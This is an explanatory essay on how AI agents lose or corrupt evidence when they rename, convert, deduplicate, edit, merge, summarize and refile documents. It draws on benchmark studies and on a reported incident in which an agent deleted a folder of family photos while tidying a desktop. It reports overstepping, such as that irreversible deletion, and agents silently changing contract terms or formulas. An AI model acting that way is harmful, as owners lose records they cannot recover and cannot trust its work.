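The name `scan0042.pdf` contains almost no information about the receipt, but it suggests that a scanner numbered the file and that `scan0041.pdf` and `scan0043.pdf`, if they exist, came from about the same time. The name `2025-03-14_receipt_paper.pdf` labels the document as a receipt for paper, dated 14 March 2025. The agent could have taken that date from the receipt or from the file's modified date, which is when the designer scanned it, and the name doesn't show which. If the designer bought the paper on 11 March, the name gives the wrong purchase date.

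Anthropic's *Prep scattered documents for a compliance audit* applies this kind of naming to more important documents. In the example, a company is preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which outside accountants examine how a service provider protects its customers' data and keeps its systems running. The company has more than 100 files with names such as `policy_v2_final.docx` and `scan0042.pdf`. The user asks Claude to rename them by document type, effective date and control area (a subject such as access control), group them by area and flag any gaps.

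In Anthropic's sample answer, Claude reviews 156 documents, finds 28 on access control but no evidence that anyone has tested the security incident response plan, and asks whether to proceed with the reorganization. This work helps auditors find documents faster, and the company learns about missing evidence before they arrive. Anthropic also says that Claude produces a mapping for the renaming. Anyone who saves it can reverse the changes if it includes the old names. But the sample answer shows only totals, and the control areas it lists account for just 82 of the 156 documents. A user who saw only this answer would be approving the new names without having read them.

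The effective date is probably the riskiest part of the name. A policy can have separate dates for its approval, when it took effect and its next review. The audit in Anthropic's example covers January to December 2024. Suppose management approved the company's first access policy on 15 December 2023, but it took effect on 1 July 2024. If the agent uses the approval date, the policy will appear to have applied for the whole audit period, and a six-month gap will be missing from the list. Using a date that is too late would add a gap that never existed.

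An auditor who opens the policy may notice the error. But descriptive names are partly meant to let people sort documents without opening them all. Anthropic suggests then asking Claude for a spreadsheet that maps each control to its supporting documents, and a wrong date could easily end up there too.

If an agent puts the wrong date in a file's new name, the mistake is harder to trace once the old name is gone. The name `policy_v2_final.docx` suggested that there had been an earlier version, and people may have used it in the email approving the policy. Old names can also be wrong, and files marked "final" often aren't, but a person who worked with the document probably chose the name. Auditors can't tell that an AI model chose the new one. The agent could avoid much of this by recording the old name, the date it used and where it found that date.

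### Converting files

Conversion changes a file's bytes, so the old hash no longer matches and can't show whether the new file is faithful to the original. The new file can look identical and still lack the parts that made the original good evidence.

To digitally sign a PDF such as `contract_signed.pdf`, a program computes a hash of the file, leaving out the space reserved for the signature. It signs that hash with a secret key and stores the result in the file. Anyone who opens the contract later can use a PDF reader to recompute the hash and check it against the signature.

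If an agent re-saves the contract to make it smaller or searchable, the software will usually rewrite the signed bytes. The signatures then no longer validate, even though the pages look the same. Printing the contract to a new PDF removes the digital signatures and leaves at most a picture of them. The PDF format lets a program add changes after the signed part so that readers can still check the original, but not every tool does this. Without valid signatures, the contract may still be binding, but the designer loses the easiest way to prove that nobody altered it.

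The client's approval, `RE colour change.eml`, contains header lines that mail programs usually hide. They show which servers handled the message and when, and often include a digital signature from the sender's mail service. They also normally identify the message the client was replying to, which is an archival bond recorded explicitly in metadata, as Duranti recommends. A PDF printout usually keeps only the sender, recipient, subject and date from the header. It also leaves out the attached proof, so the designer would have the client's approval but not the design it refers to.

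Cameras and phones store the time, the device and often the location inside each photo. Some conversion tools drop this data. If the designer's photos of the finished packaging lose it, only their file dates remain, and these may show when the agent converted the photos rather than when they were taken.

Converting office documents can also lose information. A PDF of the draft contract may leave out its tracked changes and comments. A CSV file (a plain-text table) can hold only one sheet of the mileage workbook, so the log of individual trips would be missing. Electronic invoices can lose their embedded data. Conversion programs rarely list what they have left out, so it is safest to keep the original and treat the converted file as an extra copy.

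### Removing duplicates

Hashes are the right tool for finding duplicates, but a second copy can show that a second person had the document. If a company's engineer and its director each have a copy of a safety report in their folders, this suggests that both received it. If an agent deletes the director's copy, the deletion destroys that evidence. One person's duplicates can matter too, as with the bakery's invoice saved in two folders.

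The deleted copy also had its own dates, permissions and perhaps a download address. On Windows, a copy's created date shows when someone made that copy, so it could help establish when the director got the report. A rule such as "keep the newest" makes the loss worse if it goes by the created date, because it keeps the latest copy and deletes the file it was copied from.

Lawyers' document-review software often handles duplicates by setting the extra copies aside and keeping a list of everyone who had one. An agent could similarly record every copy's path and dates before deleting anything. Deleting duplicates of ordinary documents usually saves very little space. Where space matters, GNU's `cp` can make copies that share stored data until someone changes one, on disks that support this. GNU warns that a disk error in the shared data affects both copies.

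Files with the same name can also have different contents. Scanners often restart their numbering, so another client's folder could easily contain a different `scan0042.pdf`. If an agent copies one and then the other into `Receipts` with plain GNU `cp`, the second overwrites the first by default. Bouma and colleagues found that when one file overwrites another on Windows, the result has the new file's contents and modified date but the old file's created date.

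### What the owner can get back

A backup made before the agent starts would restore most of what these operations destroy, but only if it kept the metadata. GNU's `cp -a` tries to preserve everything, but if it can't copy the extended attributes, it continues without a warning. The trash folder is less reliable, because an agent that deletes files from the command line usually bypasses it.

| Operation | Information lost | Can the owner recover it? | From where |
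|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | Old name, and its match with references elsewhere | Often, for a limited time | Backup, the agent's session history, the Windows change journal or Drive's activity panel |
| Move within a volume | Old folder and which files were beside it | Often, for a limited time | The same places |
| Move to another volume | Created date on Linux; some extended attributes | Partly | Backup; for download addresses, a Mac's central database |
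| Plain copy, then deleting the original | Created date; with plain `cp`, the modified date too | Partly | Backup, or dates inside the file |
| Copy over a file with the same name | The whole earlier file | Only if another copy exists | Backup, or a cloud drive's version history |
| Move in Google Drive | Access that people had through the old folder | Usually | Activity panel, and the old folder's sharing settings if nobody has changed them |
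| Copy in SharePoint, then deleting the original | All earlier versions | Only while the original is still recoverable | SharePoint's recycle bin or a backup |
| Conversion | Digital signatures, email headers, attachments or camera data | Not from the converted file | The original, or a copy that someone else kept |
| Deduplication | Evidence of who else had the document; the deleted copy's folder, dates and permissions | Only if something recorded them | Backup, or a list from before the deletion |

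## What is lost when an agent edits, merges or summarizes documents?

A matching hash can confirm that a moved or renamed file still has the same contents, but it doesn't help once the agent edits the file. If the designer asks an agent to correct one figure in `mileage_2025.xlsx`, the hash should change, but the new hash doesn't show whether the agent altered one cell or forty. Someone has to compare the two versions to find out, and people often delegate document work because they don't have time to read the documents themselves.

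### Twenty edits in a row

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document stays intact when an AI model edits it repeatedly. Scoring an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and writing thousands of these by hand is expensive, so the researchers paired every edit with one that reverses it. In one task, the model splits the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit, into a separate file for each category of expense. In the next, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

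The model does each step in a new session, with no memory of the previous one. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban explains that the models don't know which half of the pair they are doing, so they can't simply undo their last edit.

The researchers called their set of tasks DELEGATE-52, after the 52 professional domains it covers, which include accounting, recipes, crystallography and sheet music. Each of its 310 work environments contains a real document of a few pages, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the model doesn't need. Laban and colleagues tested 19 models and put each document through ten round trips, or 20 edits.

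To score the two versions, the researchers wrote a program for each domain that extracts the content and compares it. A character-by-character comparison would have penalized harmless reformatting and barely registered a wrong digit. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. A score of 100 means that all the content survived.

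| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

These three leading models lost about a quarter of the content on average, while the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Losses varied widely by type of document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the content, the level at which the researchers call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. The models did worse on ordinary prose than on code and other structured text, so losses may be greater for people whose folders mostly contain letters, notes and contracts.

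Damage was greater in longer documents. In a separate test in five domains, GPT 5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but only 60% of documents ten times as long. Removing unneeded files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8, though the difference after the first round trip was less than half a point. An agent working in a folder like `Studio` may have dozens of unneeded files in view.

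GPT 5.4 also lost more content when its edits varied, as they usually do when an agent tidies a folder. It kept 87% of the content after repeating the same pair of edits ten times, compared with 67% after a mixture of edits to the same documents.

Laban and colleagues also found that tasks were hardest when they involved splitting and merging documents or classifying their contents, which make up much of what people mean by reorganizing. But this result comes from one model, GPT 5.2, and the correlations are very weak, at about −0.08 (−1 would be a perfect relationship). Knowing that a task involves merging would explain less than 1% of the variation in scores. The researchers suggest that these tasks are hard because the model has to keep track of the whole document and can misplace a piece or leave it out. That is plausible, but correlations this weak are only slight evidence for it.

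Many of the edits in DELEGATE-52 are reversible only because the instructions tell the model to record the original order in a separate file. A request to "tidy this up" includes no such instruction, so a model with a perfect score could still lose the order of the designer's documents.

### Rare failures cause most of the loss

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 19.1 points over 20 edits, an average of about one point per edit, but the damage was uneven. Most round trips did little or no damage, and a few did a great deal. Laban and colleagues counted a failure as critical if the score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip. These failures caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Better models had fewer critical failures and had them later.

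By the end, 62% of Gemini's runs had had no critical failures. Critical failures lowered its score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, so they must have lowered it by an average of about 50 points in the 38% of runs that had any (scores sometimes recovered a little afterwards). The final average of 81 is therefore misleading about the typical document. Most documents were probably close to intact, and a minority had lost around half of their content.

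This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. If an agent edits 200 documents and badly damages two, an owner who opens ten at random has only about a 10% chance of picking a damaged one. If the agent had spread the same damage over all 200, a careful look at almost any of them would reveal a problem. A trial run isn't much better. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so someone who tried it once would most likely see a good result and hand over the rest of their documents.

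The damage is also hard to see in the document itself. Weak models mostly deleted content, which makes a file shorter. With the Claude 4.6 models, deletion accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong. The owner might notice a missing invoice line because the list looks short, but a line with a plausible wrong amount looks like any other.

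Asking a second AI model to check the work helps less than one might expect. When the researchers had GPT 5.4 rate how similar pairs of documents were in meaning, its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with their own scores overall, but only 0.47 when the two versions were of similar length, which is when a checker would be most useful. AI judges tended to overrate the similarity of documents that looked alike. An ordinary comparison program avoids this by marking every changed character. It works well after a small correction, but marks nearly everything as changed if the agent has split, merged or re-sorted the document.

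### How much the scores say about real use

Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking, and warns against reading it as a measure of whether people get useful work done. It also says that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own output and using specialized tools.

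In the main test, the models had no tools and had to write out the whole new document each time, including the lines nobody had asked them to change. Laban and colleagues also gave four models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. A script that moves a row copies it exactly, but the models often used the tools to write out the file again anyway. GPT 5.4 relied on code in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 in only 10%. Using tools also gave the models more text to keep track of. Microsoft says that this simple setup doesn't represent a well-built product, which seems fair.

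The method may overstate the damage in some ways and understate it in others. Few people ask for an edit and then its reverse, and the score doesn't separate the damage done by each. An owner who only wanted the ledger split would not be affected by a mistake in merging it again. On the other hand, the documents were short, and in about one step in six the models did only part of what the instruction asked. This probably raised the scores, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse.

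The newest models in the study date from March 2026. Progress has been fast, with 16 months between the two OpenAI models in the table, GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. Newer models probably lose less, and the exact scores are already out of date. The pattern of rare, large failures may last longer, because it held for all 19 models, from the weakest to the strongest.

Laban and colleagues also ran a small test in which nine image models edited six photographs and then tried to reverse the edits. The best model scored 63 after one round trip and 30 after ten. Some of the edits were drastic, such as repainting a photograph in the style of Van Gogh, and the scores measure visual resemblance, so they aren't comparable with those for text. Still, an image model used to clean up a scan, such as the designer's receipt, may redraw it, including the digits. Straightening or cropping the scan with ordinary software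 doesn't carry this risk.

### Parts of a file that nobody sees

DELEGATE-52 uses plain-text formats. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are more fragile in one respect, because much of their content doesn't appear on the page. An agent can get the visible part right and still damage formulas, hidden sheets, comments or the data behind a chart.

Wu and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Last Mile Is the File* with OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks. An agent passes a task only if it makes every required change and leaves the protected parts of the files unchanged. They collected 510 results from WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex up to 26 September 2026. Some of the Codex runs are labeled gpt-6-sol, a newer model than any in DELEGATE-52.

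| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one small edit in one file | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium: business edits, some across linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard: a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document together | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The products had different numbers of retries, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but passed only 42. In the other eight, all spreadsheets, a worksheet called `Lists` was hidden before the edit and visible afterwards. The edits lost no data, and the owner could hide the sheet again in seconds. But the designer's mileage workbook also has a hidden sheet, which lists every journey they made during the year. If an agent exposed that sheet while correcting a total, the designer might email the workbook to a client without noticing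 the change.

The hard tasks are much larger. Each involves a spreadsheet with at least 160,000 rows, a presentation of more than 100 slides and a document of roughly 90 pages, along with evidence about which changes someone has approved. All three products nearly always delivered files that opened. None of them made every required change in any task, so they would have scored zero even without checks for side effects. Side effects were also common, and all 49 sets of files that Codex delivered failed the check that other text in the document was unchanged.

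One failed check is enough to fail a task, so files that score zero may still be useful. Nobody has independently tested how well the checks match human judgment, and some are too strict. In one medium task, the checker rejected Codex's chart because its value was more precise than the rounded one in the answer key.

In one medium task, WorkBuddy produced the right numbers, but the spreadsheet no longer updated when the source data changed. The person who ran the test said WorkBuddy had replaced an `AVERAGE` formula with its result.

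The designer's mileage log shows why this is a loss of evidence as well as a nuisance. Suppose the total for December is a formula that adds up the journeys on the hidden sheet and comes to 412 km. If an agent replaces the formula with the number 412, the sheet looks the same but no longer records where the total came from. If the designer later finds that a journey of 83 km was entered as 38 and corrects it, the total will stay at 412 when it should be 457. The two sheets will then disagree, and a reader won't know which to believe.

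In another task, WorkBuddy had to change a payment deadline in a document to 30 days after acceptance. It made the change but also dropped the condition that the supplier must have sent a compliant invoice. The new sentence is shorter and reads well. Someone checking whether the agent had made the change would find "30 days" and stop there, although the document now gives the supplier better terms than anyone had approved.

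An agent can also change too little. In a third task, a new rule counted any flight at least 15 minutes late as delayed. WorkBuddy updated the rule but left a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late labelled as on time. However, it passed every check in a task that involved correcting California's electricity total in a workbook, a chart and the conclusions drawn from them.

### Edits that break the file's structure

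*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) uses the term "destructive editing" for edits that look right but break the document's underlying structure. For example, an agent may turn a table into plain text, or lose bookmarks, heading levels or the rules that limit what a user can enter in a cell. In one example from the paper, a table on a PowerPoint slide appears to have the new content, but the agent hasn't correctly updated the actual table.

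The best setup tested, GPT-5.5 in Codex with extra instructions for handling Office files, passed 67.1% of 210 tasks. The trouble caused by hidden connections is clearest in spreadsheets. Averaged over all the setups, agents did better on Excel than on any other format when making a single edit. In longer tasks on one complex file, Excel had the lowest pass rate, about 6%, because one wrong change can affect formulas throughout the workbook. PDFs had the highest, at 23%. The files were small and made for the test, so the rates may not carry over to real files, but the automatic checks agreed with a human reviewer in 122 of 128 cases.

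DocOps also supports Microsoft's point about better tools. GPT-5.5 passed 64.8% of the tasks in Codex without the extra instructions, where it could write and run its own code, but only 13.8% when it had to use a fixed set of document commands. Knowing only which model an agent uses is therefore little help in predicting how safely it will edit a file.

An agent that edits a document with code can damage the file even if the edit itself is correct. A Word document is a ZIP archive of several files written in XML, a text format that labels each element. Ding, Park and colleagues (2026), in *WordInferBench*, found that some agents unzip the document, edit the XML directly and zip it up again. When a program saves the XML, for instance, it may rename some of the prefixes used in the labels while other parts of the file still refer to the old ones. Word may then fail to open the document, or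 open it and silently discard the changes. Ding and colleagues saw this in failures they inspected, but they don't report how often it happens.

They do report how often agents left the rest of a document alone. Each task was to change the formatting of one object, such as a table or a header. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 left everything else intact in 90.6% of runs, Codex with GPT-5.5 in 62.7%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 in 55.7%. The side effects included changes to the text, although the tasks were only about formatting.

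The ability to leave the rest of a document intact seems to be separate from the ability to complete the task. Claude Code with the model GLM 5.2 completed only 36% of the tasks but left the rest of the document intact in 90.2%, almost as often as the best agent. The human volunteers completed 42.5%, fewer than the best agent's 60.2%, mostly because they overlooked some required changes. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers damaged something else, so it is unclear whether people are any more careful.

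### Merging documents

Merging can lose information even if the agent copies every word correctly. Two documents have two names, two sets of dates and perhaps two authors, but the merged document has only one of each. Unless the agent marks where each passage came from, a reader can't tell who wrote a given sentence, or when.

Suppose the designer asks an agent to combine everything about the bakery's contract into one file. The bakery has 14 days to pay in the draft and 30 in the signed contract. The agent could sensibly keep only the signed figure, but the merged file would no longer show that the parties negotiated over it. If the agent kept both figures, the file would seem to contradict itself. If it used the draft's figure by mistake, the file would state a term that the bakery never accepted. The merged file may well also lose the draft's two comments and tracked changes, which show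 who proposed what.

Merging also removes repetition, which usually makes a document easier to read. But if three people's notes of the same meeting all mention a deadline, they are better evidence of it than one person's notes. The merged version mentions the deadline once, so a reader can't tell that three people recorded it.

All of this does little harm if the three originals are still there. The merged file is then a convenient way to read them, and anyone who doubts a sentence can check it against the originals. This becomes a problem when the agent treats the originals as redundant because the merged file seems to contain everything in them.

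### What a summary leaves out

Laban and colleagues couldn't have tested summaries with their method, because it requires edits that a perfect model could reverse, and nobody can rebuild a document from its summary. A summary is meant to leave information out, so it should be judged by whether it omits things the reader will need.

The bakery's email of 21 March might say, "Happy with the darker blue in the attached proof, though Per still prefers the old one. Please go ahead with the extra work as long as it takes no more than three hours." An agent might summarize this as "The client approved the colour change." That summary is true, and it is helpful in a list of fifty emails.

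| | In the email | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Three hours of extra work at most | Missing |
| Author | A named person at the bakery | "The client" |
| Date | 21 March 2025, 16:03 | Missing |
| Disagreement | Per prefers the old colour | Missing |
| Form | A message from the client's own account, with the proof attached | A sentence written by an AI model |

If the designer later billed for five hours, the summary would support the invoice even though the email does not. The missing date would matter in a dispute over whether the designer started before getting approval. Per's objection may seem like gossip, but it would matter if Per turned out to run the bakery.

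The document's form is the easiest of these to overlook, because it isn't a statement that the summary could have included. People recognize a contract by its numbered clauses and signatures, and minutes by the list of those present. The form also shows what the document was meant to do. A quote offers a price, an invoice demands payment, and a draft does neither, but a summary of any of them could read "The packaging job costs 2,400."

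Leaving out a qualification can also make a claim broader than its author meant. If a summary turns "the drug helped the patients in this trial" into "the drug helps patients", it drops the words that limited the claim, like "no more than three hours" in the earlier example.

Better models will still omit things, because a short summary has to leave something out, and the model usually has no information about what the owner will need the document for. In March 2025, even the designer might not have guessed that the three-hour limit would be the most important part of the email.

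An omission is also harder to catch than an invented statement. A reader who finds a strange claim in a summary can check it against the source, but nothing in the summary shows what was left out.

### Beside the source or instead of it

How much this matters depends mainly on whether the source still exists. If an agent summarizes the bakery's emails and leaves the emails where they are, nothing has been lost. The summary may be wrong, but the designer can open the email, see the three-hour limit and correct the summary. A better model can also write a better summary later.

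If the agent deletes the emails, only the summary is left, and its mistakes become permanent. It is also a different record from the one it replaced. The email was the bakery's own statement from March 2025, while the summary is an AI model's statement, from December 2026, about what the bakery said. It may be authentic as a summary, but it isn't evidence of the approval in the way the email was. How a court would treat the summary and whether the law required the designer to keep the email are separate questions.

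An agent rarely needs to delete a document to summarize it. The original is more likely to be lost afterward, in the way that Claude's list of "Duplicates" could have led to the loss of the three budgets. For example, an agent might write an overview of twelve sets of meeting notes, describe the notes as redundant and offer to remove them. The owner finds nothing wrong with the overview and agrees, but can't tell from the overview alone what it left out.

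People may also use a summary in place of its source while the source still exists. If the agent moves the old emails into a folder called `Archive` and puts the overview at the top of the client's folder, people will read the overview. The next agent will read it too, and may summarize it again or use it to answer a question about what the bakery agreed to. If the overview isn't clearly marked as a summary, with links to the emails it covers, that agent could count it as a second document confirming what the email says.

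## How well do agents reorganize files, in tests and in practice?

An agent that only moves files can't change their contents, but it can put them in the wrong folder. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do this, using records whose original arrangement the researchers knew.

### Putting scattered records back

Each of the 150 tasks starts with 36 to 60 short text files in one inbox. They come from public sources that sort them on two levels:

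- sentences from meeting summaries, by meeting and then by section of the summary
- entries from a software issue tracker, by main issue and then by subtask
- excerpts from design proposals for Kubernetes, a large software project, by the group responsible and then by proposal

Ou and colleagues shuffled the files, renamed them with codes such as `F023` and hid the old paths. They told the agent which two levels to sort by. The agent then had to move every file into a folder without renaming, editing or copying any of them. An agent that lost or changed a file scored zero for that task.

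To score the rest, the researchers compared the old and new arrangements three records at a time. For example, the designer's receipt and signed contract were both in `Packaging` and the mileage log was elsewhere, so the receipt and contract are the closer pair. A new arrangement agrees with the old one if it keeps those two closer together. It conflicts if it makes a different pair closer, for example by putting the receipt in `Accounts` with the mileage log. If the three files end up in three unrelated folders, or all in the same one, no pair is closer and the relation is lost.

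The designer's six files have 16 such relations. If an agent sorts them into Receipts, Contracts, Email and Accounts, 6 relations survive and 10 are lost, though none conflict. The Structure Score is based on the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the old relations that the agent kept (here 6 of 16) and the share of the agent's own relations that match the old ones (here all 6). That mean is about 55 out of 100. The benchmark averages each share over the two levels of the hierarchy before taking the harmonic mean, then deducts up to 20% for surplus folders with only one item. Folder names don't affect the score.

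A reorganization that separated a receipt from its job would still score about 55, so a middling score doesn't rule out a lot of damage. Even placing records at random in a plausible set of folders scored 17 to 20.

Ou and colleagues tested 45 systems, combining nine models with five *harnesses*. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, keeps its history and ends the session. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in DeepSeek's harness, averaged 83.2, and the worst averaged 52.5. The last two columns of the table show the median system with detailed data.

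| Records | Best score | Relations kept between upper-level groups | Relations kept within them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 77.8 | 38% | 46% |
| Issue tracker | 77.9 | 40% | 68% |
| Design proposals | 95.8 | 87% | 99% |

### Right neighbours, wrong parent

For all three kinds of record, agents were better at keeping close neighbours together than at placing the resulting groups correctly. This was clearest with the design proposals, where in 596 of 1,250 outputs the agent reassembled every proposal correctly but made mistakes in grouping the proposals. In one task, an agent put all 36 excerpts back into their 12 proposals, then filed a proposal from the storage group under the applications group. This result would have passed a check that every file was present and unchanged.

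The most common mistake with the issue tracker was leaving out the folders for the main issues, which half of the outputs did. A reader might then see 13 subtasks side by side, with no sign that they belonged to two main issues.

The meeting summaries were hard at both levels. Agents opened nearly every note, but 54% of their folders mixed notes from different meetings. In one task, the notes came from four meetings and the agent made three folders named after phases of the project. Those folders made sense as topics, but eight of the nine subfolders combined notes from two to four meetings. The directors of the Archives nationales also sorted papers by subject, but they did it on purpose, while the agents had instructions to sort by meeting.

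A record's contents often don't show where it belongs. Ou and colleagues rejected any design excerpt that named the group responsible, so the agent had to infer the group from the subject. In 22 of the 50 issue-tracker tasks, records with identical text belonged to different subtasks, so the agent couldn't tell them apart by reading them. The designer's receipt has the same problem because it doesn't mention the bakery.

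The instructions also told agents to choose the best-supported folder even when the evidence was inconclusive, and not to create a catch-all folder. A guess therefore looks the same as a well-supported placement. Agents that tidy people's files often work this way without being told to, since an owner who asks for a tidy folder rarely wants some files left unsorted.

The choice of harness made little difference. On average, no harness moved the score by more than a point, while the models' averages ranged over 27 points. In the DocOps tests of document editing, by contrast, the tools mattered a great deal. Filing needs only a few simple operations, so presumably any reasonable set of tools is enough and the hard part is deciding what belongs where. More thinking time didn't help the one system that Ou and colleagues tried it on.

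Across three runs of that system with identical settings, the average score barely changed, but the score on a single task moved by about 6 points. In the issue-tracker tasks, most of the large changes occurred because the agent added the upper level in one run and omitted it in another. Someone who gives the same instruction for two similar folders could easily get two different layouts.

These scores don't directly predict what would happen in `Studio`, where an agent can see the old paths, which already contain most of the answer. InfoOrgBench is closer to a test of whether an agent could rebuild the arrangement if it were lost. It also counts only one arrangement as right, though Ou and colleagues acknowledge that others may be useful. For example, someone who wants to know what four meetings decided about price may well prefer folders by topic.

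The tasks also overlap heavily, and all the issue-tracker tasks draw on the same three main issues. The study left out some stronger models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models did better than their predecessors (Claude Haiku 5.5 beat Haiku 4.5 by almost 11 points), so 83.2 probably won't remain the best score for long.

### Can software restore a lost grouping?

Ou and colleagues also found that GPT-6.1 Sol rebuilt the whole hierarchy exactly in 30 of the 50 design tasks, but in only one of the 50 meeting tasks and two of the 50 issue-tracker tasks. Similarly, asking an agent to undo a bad tidy-up by working out the old folders may go well if the files show what they belong to, but will probably go badly if they don't.

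Archivists had asked software companies about this before the current agents existed. Allegrezza's *L'intelligenza artificiale al servizio degli archivi digitali* (2025) reports a survey for the InterPARES Trust AI project. The researchers started with about 300 companies that offered AI for managing documents, narrowed the list to 28 and received answers from 13 by February 2023. They tried to speak to engineers instead of sales managers, whom they expected to exaggerate.

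| Can the product... | Companies answering yes, of 13 |
|---|---|
| file records in the right folder, at least semi-automatically? | 10 |
| infer which records belong together? | 9 |
| infer who created or received a record when the metadata is missing? | 7 |
| rebuild groupings that have been lost? | 5 |

Fewer companies said yes as the questions moved from filing towards provenance, and most positive answers came with conditions. One company could rebuild groupings only where the documents' text revealed the logic behind them, and another said success often depended on the available metadata. A third company's software could find the names of people and organizations in a record but would not "infer the role of that entity in the provenance of the record".

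These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and Allegrezza says some may be too optimistic. Some companies also used words such as "classification" differently from archivists, so a few may have misunderstood the questions. Allegrezza concludes that AI can't restore a lost archival bond without information about the old structure or a good deal of human help. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but this conclusion still fits the InfoOrgBench results for meetings and issues, because even a better model can't read information that isn't in the file.

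### What a good arrangement is worth

*Librarian Agents* (Singh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it matters where files are when agents can search thousands of them in seconds. One AI model, the builder, reads a collection of documents, writes summaries of them, arranges the summaries in folders and links each one to its sources. A second model then uses the summaries to answer questions that the builder has never seen.

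On collections that each served several questions, the second model answered 64% of the questions correctly using the trained builder's files, compared with 24% using the untrained builder's. But the trained builder wrote about 13 times as many summaries, so it's unclear how much the folders contributed to the improvement. Singh and colleagues therefore kept the summaries the same and changed only their arrangement.

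| Arrangement | Correct answers | Tokens used to navigate |
|---|---|---|
| As the builder left it | 55.9% | 3,635 |
| Flattened, with no folders | 57.7% | 5,497 |
| Shuffled into the wrong places | 51.7% | 3,612 |

Removing the folders made the second model read about 50% more but didn't make its answers worse. Shuffling the files lowered accuracy by about four points and didn't reduce how much the model read. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly three points, so the drop may be partly chance. If the drop is real, misfiling does more harm than having no folders, probably because a model keeps searching through unsorted files but relies on what it finds in a folder with a promising name. The errors in InfoOrgBench, where intact groups sit under the wrong parent, would then be worse for later readers than an unsorted inbox.

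The builder can delete its own summaries but not the original documents. One question was about a video-game player's previous team, which the summaries had left out. The second model found the answer by following a link to the original file.

In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how names and folders affect the cost of a search. They used 100 questions about a large set of documents, which they stored in either one flat folder or a tree ten levels deep, with either descriptive names or random strings of characters, for four arrangements in all. Agents made 3 to 6 searches per question with descriptive names in a flat folder, and 7 to 16 with random names in the deep tree. Every search costs money because the model has to process its whole session again at each step.

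This result supports some of the tidying people want. Renaming `scan0042.pdf` would help the next agent find the receipt. It is weaker evidence about folders, because Park and colleagues built the deep tree for the experiment, not to record which documents belonged to which job.

Park and colleagues also found a way to speed up the search without moving or renaming anything. A program built an index that the agent could query, with one table for the files' paths and attributes and another for the headings inside them. With a small model, GPT-6 Luna, the index alone lowered the average cost of a question by 32%. Agents found the right files in 5.6 steps instead of 8.1. When the index was combined with the other techniques, the small model sometimes misread the tables, which slightly lowered its accuracy.

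Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *HippoCamp*, argue for using the old arrangement as evidence. They built three realistic personal computers for a fictional student, lawyer and financial analyst, using the files of people they had interviewed. The test has more than 2,000 files and 581 questions. The best agent correctly answered 63% of the factual questions and 48% of those about the owner's habits and preferences. The study used models from early 2026 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

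Software that relies on content alone can retrieve irrelevant files. When asked what the owner usually does each week for their health, one system retrieved Walmart's annual report, probably because company reports also mention health. The best agent found actual health records but attributed the routine to the owner's pet.

Yang and colleagues argue that folders, dates, attachments and version histories "encode organizational intent", which a search by similar wording ignores. They recommend that agents use this structure to decide where to look. This is plausible, but they based it on a study of errors and didn't test the same agents with the structure removed. The best agent did answer 90% of factual questions about the lawyer's orderly files and only 31% about the student's. However, the student also had far more photos, videos and audio, which are harder for a model to interpret.

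This advice is consistent with the flattening experiment, where removing folders did not reduce accuracy, because Singh and colleagues' files were summaries written to make sense by themselves. A receipt, a photo or a page of figures often doesn't make sense by itself, so folders probably matter most for files that are hardest to understand from their contents alone.

### Three deletions

Most of what the public knows about how agents handle files in practice comes from accidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork on 7 February 2026 to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files, and the agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos.

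NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* quotes Davidov's explanation that the agent was trying to rename something and deleted the folder by accident. The agent worked through the terminal, where commands act on files directly, so the photos never went to the Trash. NDTV doesn't give the command, and it is unclear how a rename became a deletion. Neither Time Machine, Apple's backup program, nor disk-recovery tools helped. Apple support then pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

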